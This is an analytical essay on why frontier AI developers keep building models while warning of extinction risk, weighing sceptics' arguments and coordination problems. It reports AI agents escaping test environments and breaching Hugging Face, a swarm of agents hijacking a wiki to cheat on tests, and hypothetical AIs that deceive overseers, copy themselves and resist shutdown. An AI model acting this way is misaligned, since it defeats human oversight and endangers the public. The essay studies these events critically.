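# Building AI While Acknowledging Existential Risk, and the Case for International Coordination

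## What AI developers say about the danger, and the three questions this raises

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta train general-purpose AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Senior people at all five companies have publicly warned that AI could endanger humanity, and several have said it could kill everyone. All five companies continue to build more capable models. Some critics call this incoherent, some call it reckless, and others think the warnings are overblown. A common defence is that the technology will be built anyway, so it is better for careful developers to build it. Anyone who offers this defence also has to say whether it obliges them to accept binding international limits on their own work.

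Many people outside the field first encountered the puzzle in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces much of his thread. Coxon claimed that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

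Coxon asked, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" In his answer, which TheWrap quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel bound to do the work themselves.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

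Coxon's central claim is about what other people believe, and it rests largely on private conversations that outsiders cannot check. His former colleagues' public replies are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means trying to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next ten years and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply confirms slightly less than Coxon claimed, because ten years extends well past the end of the decade. Hubinger also thought the risk from present models was low. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many readers took his post for a gaffe or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, and people still dispute whether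 such statements are sincere.

### The Hugging Face incident

Coxon pointed to an event two months earlier that later policy proposals also cite. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction, escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach prompted lawmakers and researchers to call for stricter oversight of autonomous AI systems. Earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report cited by LBC, a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website and used it as a base for cheating in tests and for other rogue behaviour. Huamani notes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real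 computer systems.

Coxon called such events "warning shots". He also told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the degree that extinction would require. The incident is evidence about whether developers can contain their current systems, but it provides little direct evidence about how much more dangerous a far more capable system would be.

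### What the words mean

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The introductory site *Existential Risk* defines the term similarly. If people survived but permanently lost all say over their future, that would count, but a war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would not.

The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition does not require consciousness, although some press accounts add self-awareness. The US administration also uses the word for AI in general, so a political document with "superintelligence" in its title may be about systems already on sale. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most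 capable general-purpose models of its time.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. A model writes the code, designs the experiments and interprets the results that go into the next model, which does the same work better or faster, and so on. People who fear this process mostly fear its speed, because each round could leave human overseers less time to understand the current model before the next round begins. Hubinger worries about this path to catastrophe. Axios lists others under "doom", including people using AI to design biological weapons, and an autonomous system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down.

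Proposals for slowing down AI use several terms that are easy to confuse. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance while development continues. A pause temporarily stops some or all frontier development. A ban forbids a kind of system with no end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress the week before Coxon's post, includes both a ban and a pause. According to TheWrap, it would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence, and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Everyday usage is looser. Coxon suggested a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is a pause under these definitions. OpenAI and Anthropic said they "paused" some evaluations after the summer's break-outs, which is a narrower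 use of the word than a legislator would intend.

### What company leaders have said

Two of the most prominent warnings came from Elon Musk, years before he started xAI, and Sam Altman, before OpenAI existed. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that if he had to guess at humanity's "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. Altman opened a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal could find a use for resources that people need, and might wipe humanity out without caring about it either way. He also called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" and thought it made timing difficult to forecast with confidence.

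DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg discussed extinction from badly built AI in a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, a year after the company's founding, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. TIME reports that he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

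In 2023, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a joint statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* quotes Altman telling a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". In November 2023, however, he told an interviewer that he did not expect everyone to go extinct and thought the world was heading somewhere wonderful.

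The later statements from Google and Anthropic are steadier. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the podcast Hard Fork that it is "nonsense to put a probability on it" but that the risk is "non-zero", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He declined to give a number because experts as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 talk he said AI was a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error" over the next decade, and disagreed with industry colleagues who find the risks overblown. In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay about a transition that "will test who we are as a species". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage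 unless people intervene quickly and well.

Meta was late to acknowledge the danger. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence division, published an essay on X that treated the fear as valid. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) sets out his reasoning. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been unsolved for 167 years. Wang wrote that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than that, so a lack of raw intelligence no longer keeps AI from automating its own development. Once it does, AI could progress faster than people can understand or monitor, and Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully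 unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

The inference has a gap, because Wang himself listed "experimentation" among the remaining obstacles, in a passage that TheWrap quotes, and experiments make up much of AI research. His essay is also milder than Altman's 2015 post in one respect. He warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and the published extracts contain no prediction of extinction. An irreversible handover would still be an existential catastrophe under the definition above. Wang conceded that leaders of other labs had said much of this before him. He added the claim that the path is not inevitable, and he called it a "lazy" habit of the industry to assume otherwise.

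### What the percentages measure

Journalists often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei's answer has the longest record. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted a range from him in October 2023, probably from an interview released on the sixth of that month, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), which has a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he gave the top of that range again on stage in Washington two years later. Fortune (2026) has the fullest wording of the answer from Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

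| Who | When, and where it appears | Figure | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011, LessWrong interview | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, if people build the AI badly |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023, Newcomer | 10% to 25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025, Axios | 25% | AI's future going "really, really badly" |
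| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025, Axios | As high as 20% | "P(doom)", with no event or deadline attached |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | By August 2026, Fortune | 10% to 20% | Human extinction within three decades |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026, TheWrap | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

These figures do not measure the same thing. Legg's is conditional on a particular failure, while Hinton's and Hubinger's cover periods that end twenty years apart. Amodei's wording includes disasters that people would survive and does not specify how much of his 25% is extinction. News reports nevertheless often set his figure beside Hinton's range as though both were odds of extinction.

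No one derives the numbers from past cases either, because there are none. Legg said in 2011 that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Ibrahim told Fortune that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. The table does support the modest claim that these people do not regard the danger as negligible. Musk seems to have accepted it. In July 2025 he said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

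### Three questions

"Why are they still building it?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

One question is whether an executive can consistently believe that AI will surpass the best scientists, cure diseases and remake the economy, but that talk of extinction is fantasy. The two views conflict if any system that powerful could also do irreversible harm. The question does not arise for a sceptic who thinks AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, because the sceptic does not expect it to have that much power.

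Another question is what someone like Hubinger, who accepts the danger and works at a frontier developer, should do. The answer depends not only on the belief that AI might kill everyone but also on what the person hopes to gain, who bears the risk, and what would happen if they stopped. Axios asks its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing could decline to build that aircraft, whereas the colleagues Coxon describes believe that if they decline to build AI, someone less careful will build it.

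The remaining question is what that belief commits them to. If a company builds dangerous technology only because its rivals would otherwise build it with less care, its reason depends on what those rivals are free to do, which an enforceable agreement among states could change. Would a developer who gives this reason then have to support such an agreement and accept its limits on their own work? The answer may be different for someone who builds AI chiefly for the medicines it might discover.

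## Can one expect AI to transform the world and deny that it could destroy it?

AI developers often describe the promise and the danger together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company post of June 2026, is typical. Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successors "could bring enormous good for the world", and that it might also make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems. Other people accept the promise and wave the danger away. The argument that they cannot consistently do so runs like this:

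1. The developer expects AI powerful enough to remake science, the economy and national security.
2. Power on that scale can do irreversible harm if people misuse it or if the AI escapes their control.
3. The developer has no grounds for near-certainty that neither will happen.
4. So the developer must give existential catastrophe a probability too large to ignore.

The argument won't persuade a sceptic who rejects line 1. The step from irreversible harm to existential catastrophe is also rather quick, and needs some estimate of how often a failure would be existential rather than terrible but survivable.

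### What the probabilities commit a person to

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that very powerful AI arrives. If it does, the developer sees a 5% chance that people lose control of it, and if they lose control, a 10% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. These numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Multiplied together they give

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045

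which is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. If the catastrophe killed everyone, then among 8 billion people that comes to 36 million expected deaths. "Expected" here means an average over possible futures: in most of them this particular disaster kills nobody, and in a few it kills everybody. (Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive but permanently powerless, so 36 million slightly misdescribes the loss.)

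The multiplication works because each figure is conditional on the one before it. The general rule is

P(existential catastrophe) ≥ P(powerful AI) × P(control fails, given powerful AI) × P(the failure is existential, given that control fails)

with "at least" in place of "equals" because there are other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse. A developer who accepts all three illustrative figures and then puts the overall chance at one in a million has made a mistake in arithmetic. Coherence demands no more than that. It fixes no particular number, and it doesn't tell the developer which belief to revise.

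For the total to be negligible, say one in a million, a developer who keeps the 90% and the 10% must put the chance of losing control at about 1 in 90,000. That is a great deal of confidence to have about a technology that does not exist yet. But moderate doubts can also multiply to a small total, a possibility line 3 omits. Someone who keeps the 90% but gives 1% to losing control and 1% to the loss being existential ends up at 0.009%, or roughly 1 in 11,000, without being nearly certain about anything. That still leaves 720,000 expected deaths, and whether a risk of that size is worth running is a separate question.

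Several critics object to putting a probability on AI risk at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a grounded probability requires either a set of similar past cases, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and AI risk has neither. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens the estimates circulating at OpenAI and Anthropic to late-night talk in a student dormitory. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that even disputing the numbers concedes too much, because the industry has already set the terms of the debate.

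These critics are right that nobody should defend 0.45%, or Hubinger's 10%, as a measurement. But someone who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe can't also say that it is one in a million.

### Perhaps AI will be another electricity

Electricity transformed the world without threatening to end it, so transforming the world does not by itself make a technology an existential danger. Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on this comparison. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be one too. The word is easy to misunderstand, and five months later they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

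Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is mostly about speed. A laboratory may find a better method quickly, but somebody then has to turn it into a product, and firms have to reorganise around it. Electric dynamos had almost no effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same lag in generative AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used it, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, institutions have that time to notice problems and fix them.

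A sceptic can hold this view without contradiction, but a frontier developer can't easily adopt it. The developer in line 1 expects systems that outdo the best scientists and perhaps design their own successors, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is incoherent as people usually conceive it. An executive who promises investors a new kind of mind and then assures regulators that it is only another technology like electricity is combining the premises of one worldview with the conclusion of its rival.

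The view also has two gaps where this argument is strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and line 1 is partly about security. They also hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a problem for that claim, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents also dispute the timescales. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the pair's theses, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor, to their credit, made predictions that could fail. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply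 on the website LessWrong, claims that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. The persuasion prediction is harder to falsify than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted experiments in which an AI talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people give to charity anyway.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects line 1 more bluntly. Writing the day after Anthropic employees had discussed extinction in public, he said that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are possible, he thinks they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that scaling up large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) will not be nearly enough. He blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments,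 and he expects companies that keep behaving this way to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

The companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls this a rhetorical crutch that futurists have used since the 1960s. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this shows a helpful technology but no "great leap". Writing code is only part of research, and an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Still, such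 a large increase in well under two years makes it hard to be confident that self-improvement is many breakthroughs away.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares the standard extinction story with what happened between 2023 and 2025, and finds no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that people could not fix. The lack of self-improvement is useful evidence about how near the danger was in 2025. The lack of lethal misalignment is much weaker evidence, because nobody had yet built a system capable of it, and if one had caused extinction, nobody would have survived to report it.

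The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the idea of superintelligence itself. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Scott Alexander quotes him as arguing that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting on it. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass humans. He says his argument needs nothing more than this. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. An AI that has to wait for a cell culture to grow is slower than one that can work everything out by reasoning alone, which gives people time but doesn't limit how capable the AI eventually becomes.

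Some scepticism is only about dates. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but insists that AI has many real risks. One can agree with all of this and still accept line 4 for 2045.

### Perhaps people can keep control

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, expects too much from AI to use the electricity defence. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably not from LLMs. He bases his confidence in its safety on a different design, in which systems would learn how the physical world works, plan their actions and pursue an objective within built-in guardrails. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described these systems as "controllable and safe by design",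 unlike LLMs, whose safety comes from fine-tuning, a round of further training after the main one. He compares the remaining risk to that of flying. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that current systems certainly pose no existential risk and that believing otherwise about AI is "a big jump to make".

Aircraft are safe because engineers and regulators worked hard to make them so, and by comparing AI to flying, LeCun is predicting that people will do the same for AI. His view that the danger is manageable depends on their doing that work. It also offers little reassurance to frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they train LLMs, which LeCun says are not safe by design, and he criticizes the method they use to make them safe.

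Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't depend on any one design but lists ordinary engineering tools, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the cybersecurity rule of giving a program no more access than its task requires. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with a factory. A system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards is a harder case. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

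They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero, nobody yet knows whether it is, and research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. It's an odd example for a sceptic to choose, because astronomers did not treat 2% as zero while they waited for the measurements. A developer who accepts the analogy still has to do the research needed to measure the risk.

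*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), a Noema magazine article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a different case for control. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so this is partly a developer's argument. The article identifies three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and altering its environment. It argues that AI can do none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and keep humanity alive. For humans to become dispensable, mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation would all have to run without them. At each step in that direction, people could see the danger growing and stop.

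They also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however small its probability. The comparison is fair against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but the example above multiplies by a finite number, 8 billion, so a critic has to say which of its three probabilities is too high.

Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers must, at some level, regard extinction as a remote possibility, because they would not want to shut their field down. Hubinger is a counterexample, since he accepts the danger and still works on AI.

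*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the checkpoints argument premise by premise and rejects it. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) The paper divides the checkpoints into those before anyone builds a superintelligence and those after. It considers most of the later ones worthless, because a system that beats people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The earlier checkpoints would require people to recognise that the next model was the dangerous one, and then agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not foresee. And when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading lab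 joined it.

Their account of what happens afterwards depends heavily on how "superintelligence" is defined. If it means being far better than people at nearly everything, then it includes being better at evading shutdown, and the sceptic mainly doubts that anything will ever fit the definition. Their point about recognition and agreement is stronger because it doesn't require that assumption. A checkpoint lowers the risk only if somebody is willing to stop at it. Richards and colleagues do accept that there is some risk, writing that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is unlikely but "not an impossibility".

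### The danger without a rogue AI

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, holds something close to the combination that the four-line argument attacks. He has at times suggested that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the mental range of a person, may already be here. Yet he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he ranks extinction by AI alongside aliens landing tomorrow. He wouldn't rule it out, but he thinks the idea comes mainly from science fiction. He then named some existential risks he does consider real, starting with biological warfare.

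That list is a problem for Kaplan, for a reason the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives in *ASI existential risk* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Nielsen thinks the long dispute over whether AI will go rogue has misled people, because many find the rogue scenario implausible and so dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the danger lies in the power that such systems confer, whoever wields it. If AI makes biological warfare much easier, then part of the risk that Kaplan takes seriously is a risk from AI.

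Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to build, and that the power to destroy inevitably comes with it. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that discovers useful truths at great speed will also discover dangerous ones. The worst would be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that such a recipe exists, but nobody knows whether it does.

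Nielsen asks the reader to imagine a doomsday cult that requests from an ASI a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, recruited more than 10,000 people in Japan, and by one historian's account police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Its attacks killed dozens, far fewer than it wanted. Nielsen worries in part that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

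Nielsen thinks that training models to refuse dangerous requests won't provide protection for long, because other people can build or modify models that don't refuse. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Anyone who expects AI to design new medicines can't claim that it will be too weak to design a pathogen, so their case for safety has to rely on guardrails.

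Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defences belong elsewhere. They argue that information about bioweapons is already online, that screening orders for dangerous materials works whether or not the attacker used AI, and that AI also helps defenders. Nielsen considers something like this the best sceptical reply. People usually let technology advance and deal with problems as they come up, and he expects that to keep working in the short term. He is less sure that institutions could keep up if capabilities jump, or that every attack has an affordable defence. The disagreement is mainly about these two points, and neither side has the data to settle it. Nielsen says the subject is still at the stage of toy models, as climate science was when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide. He also counts disasters that would kill "only" hundreds of millions, so some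 of the risks that worry him are not existential.

Misuse adds a separate risk. Suppose LeCun turns out to be right and nobody ever loses control of an AI system, so the 5% in the earlier example becomes zero. If there is still a 2% chance that somebody uses powerful AI for mass destruction, and a 5% chance that the result is existential (both figures are again invented), the total risk is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.09%, or 7.2 million expected deaths.

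### Which beliefs fit together

Someone contradicts themselves if they expect AI to surpass the best scientists, accept both that there is a real chance people will misuse or lose control of it and that a real share of those failures would be existential, and still call the risk nil. It is also inconsistent to say that no one can estimate the risk and then treat it as negligible. Someone can consistently deny the risk by rejecting one of the first three claims, but the rejection needs a strong argument.

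People who sound equally dismissive of existential risk from AI often make quite different claims. One is that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe at all. Newport comes closest to this view, which is consistent with his expectation that the labs won't build anything that powerful. The same claim would be strange coming from a company that says it is building superintelligence. Kaplan, like Richards and colleagues, calls the risk small. They accept that a catastrophe could happen, so they need to explain why the probability is low. Kaplan's remark about science fiction explains where the fear came from but doesn't show that it is mistaken. LeCun calls the risk manageable, which is compatible with its being enormous if nobody manages it.

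Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 remark about takeover fears doesn't fit neatly into any of these. He dismissed one route to catastrophe but didn't address misuse. He also made the remark years before Meta had a superintelligence division, so it doesn't show that he holds both beliefs now.

Of the three positions, a frontier developer can most easily defend the claim that the risk is manageable. The developer can still expect great things from AI, but its case for safety then depends on a prediction about what people will do. The developer has to explain who will manage the risk and how, and what the developer would do if it learned they had failed.

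## What kind of inconsistency the critics allege

Critics who ask "Why are they still building it?" may be making any of at least five accusations. The builders may hold contradictory beliefs. They may act against their own beliefs and aims, which is practical inconsistency. They may be insincere and not believe their own warning. They may be hypocrites, who ask others to do what they don't do themselves. Or they may be consistent but wrong. Evidence for one of these accusations often doesn't support another. A leaked memo in which an executive laughed at the idea of extinction would prove insincerity, but it would clear that executive of practical inconsistency, because someone who doesn't believe AI is dangerous isn't acting against their beliefs by building it.

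### "This is dangerous" and "I am building it"

Beliefs contradict each other when they can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. But "AI could kill everyone" and "I am building AI" can both be true, and Hubinger thinks they are.

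To prove that someone holds contradictory beliefs, a critic needs incompatible statements that the person made about the same thing at roughly the same time. An example would be giving a 10% chance of extinction in an interview and telling regulators that same month that the chance is negligible. Two of Altman's statements seem to conflict, but they don't prove contradictory belief, because the first may have been a joke and he could have changed his mind in the eight years between them. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't expect everyone to go extinct.

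Practical inconsistency works differently. The encyclopedia's example is a person who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on their bike now, and doesn't intend to get on the bike. No belief contradicts another, but the aim, the belief and the missing intention don't fit together. The equivalent charge against an AI developer is:

1. The developer aims not to raise the chance of human extinction.
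2. The developer believes that this requires them to stop building frontier AI.
3. The developer does not intend to stop.

Coxon's question leaves out line 1 and most of line 2. To accept line 2, developers must think that their building AI makes the danger greater than it would be without them, not just that AI is dangerous. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for the whole world, and doesn't measure how much his own work adds to or reduces that risk. Many developers reject line 2 because they think someone less careful would build the same thing. Others might reject line 1 because they would accept a slightly higher chance of extinction in return for curing enough diseases.

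The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to resolve this sort of inconsistency: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief that connects them. A developer could stop building, decide that something else matters more, or conclude that stopping wouldn't help. Any of these would restore coherence, but that doesn't make the choice a good one. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, so picking up a cleaver would make Jo more coherent.

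Proving the charge therefore requires evidence that the developer accepts both line 1 and line 2, and few people will admit to line 2 unprompted. Rejecting line 2 is also the most convenient way to answer the charge, since it lets the developer keep the job and a clear conscience. That is a reason to check the rejection carefully, though it may still be correct.

### Hockey players without helmets

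Most hockey players in the 1960s didn't wear helmets, but many wanted a rule requiring them. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quotes a player who told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them. Players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. According to the Taipei Times (2005), they almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

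These players' preferences are consistent. Each prefers a league where everybody wears a helmet to one where nobody does, and each prefers to leave his own off whatever the others do. Schelling treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which the choice that is best for each person leaves all of them worse off.

Suppose five AI companies are each deciding whether to race or hold back. Using invented numbers, a company gains 3 units by racing, but each company that races also takes 1 unit from all five, including itself. Each company gets 0 if all five hold back and 3 − 5 = −2 if all five race. But a company that switches from holding back to racing always gains 3 and loses only 1, so all five race, even though all of them would vote for a rule against racing.

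Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group that benefits from holding back when nobody else does. Here *k* is 4. If four companies hold back and one races, the four get −1 each, which is better than the −2 they would get if all five raced. If only three hold back, they get −2 each, so they gain nothing. Sometimes no group is large enough, as in Schelling's example of whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will benefit from their own restraint. Developers who worry about rivals abroad fear that they are in the same position.

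So a company can call for a limit on AI development and keep building until the limit arrives, without contradicting itself. The analogy also suggests that a promise to hold back alone may not be kept. After a stick injured his teammate Teddy Green's brain, Don Awrey declared that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he had not done so, as Boston's television viewers knew.

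But a hockey player without a helmet mainly risks his own skull, whereas a frontier developer endangers everyone. Suppose the prize for racing rises from 3 to 6. All five companies now race and get 6 − 5 = 1 each, which they prefer to 0, so they no longer want a rule. If the public bears the same losses and gets none of the prize, each member of the public ends up at −5. (Anyone who shares in AI's benefits would lose less, or might gain.) If hockey players stopped wanting helmets, that would be mostly their own business, but a developer is more like a player whose stick might kill a spectator. Competition explains why a developer races, but the public is owed a better justification.

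### The egalitarian who keeps the money

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked how people who believe in equality can be rich and think they are living up to their principles. In his lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, he admits that he earned a good deal more than most people and gave away only a fraction of it. He grew up among communists in Montreal, a few of whom were capitalists. Just after touring the Soviet Union, one of these capitalists told Cohen, in a plush office in the building the man owned, how wonderful it was to see factories run without capitalists.

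Cohen accepted that rich egalitarians believed in equality, but wanted to know how they could think their behaviour matched that belief. A rich egalitarian who says "I ought to give more, but I'm no saint" admits to falling short and offers an excuse, while one who says "I have done nothing wrong" needs a justification. AI developers who call their work necessary, as Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic do, also need a justification.

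Some defences of the rich egalitarian resemble things AI developers say, such as that one person's money is a drop in the ocean. Cohen replies that the money can still transform the lives of the people who receive it, and that rich egalitarians already give smaller amounts. An AI company can't easily claim to be so insignificant, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier. But the egalitarian has less of an excuse on this point than the developer, because a donation helps its recipients whatever other rich people do, while a company that stops may help nobody if its rivals hire its staff and serve its customers.

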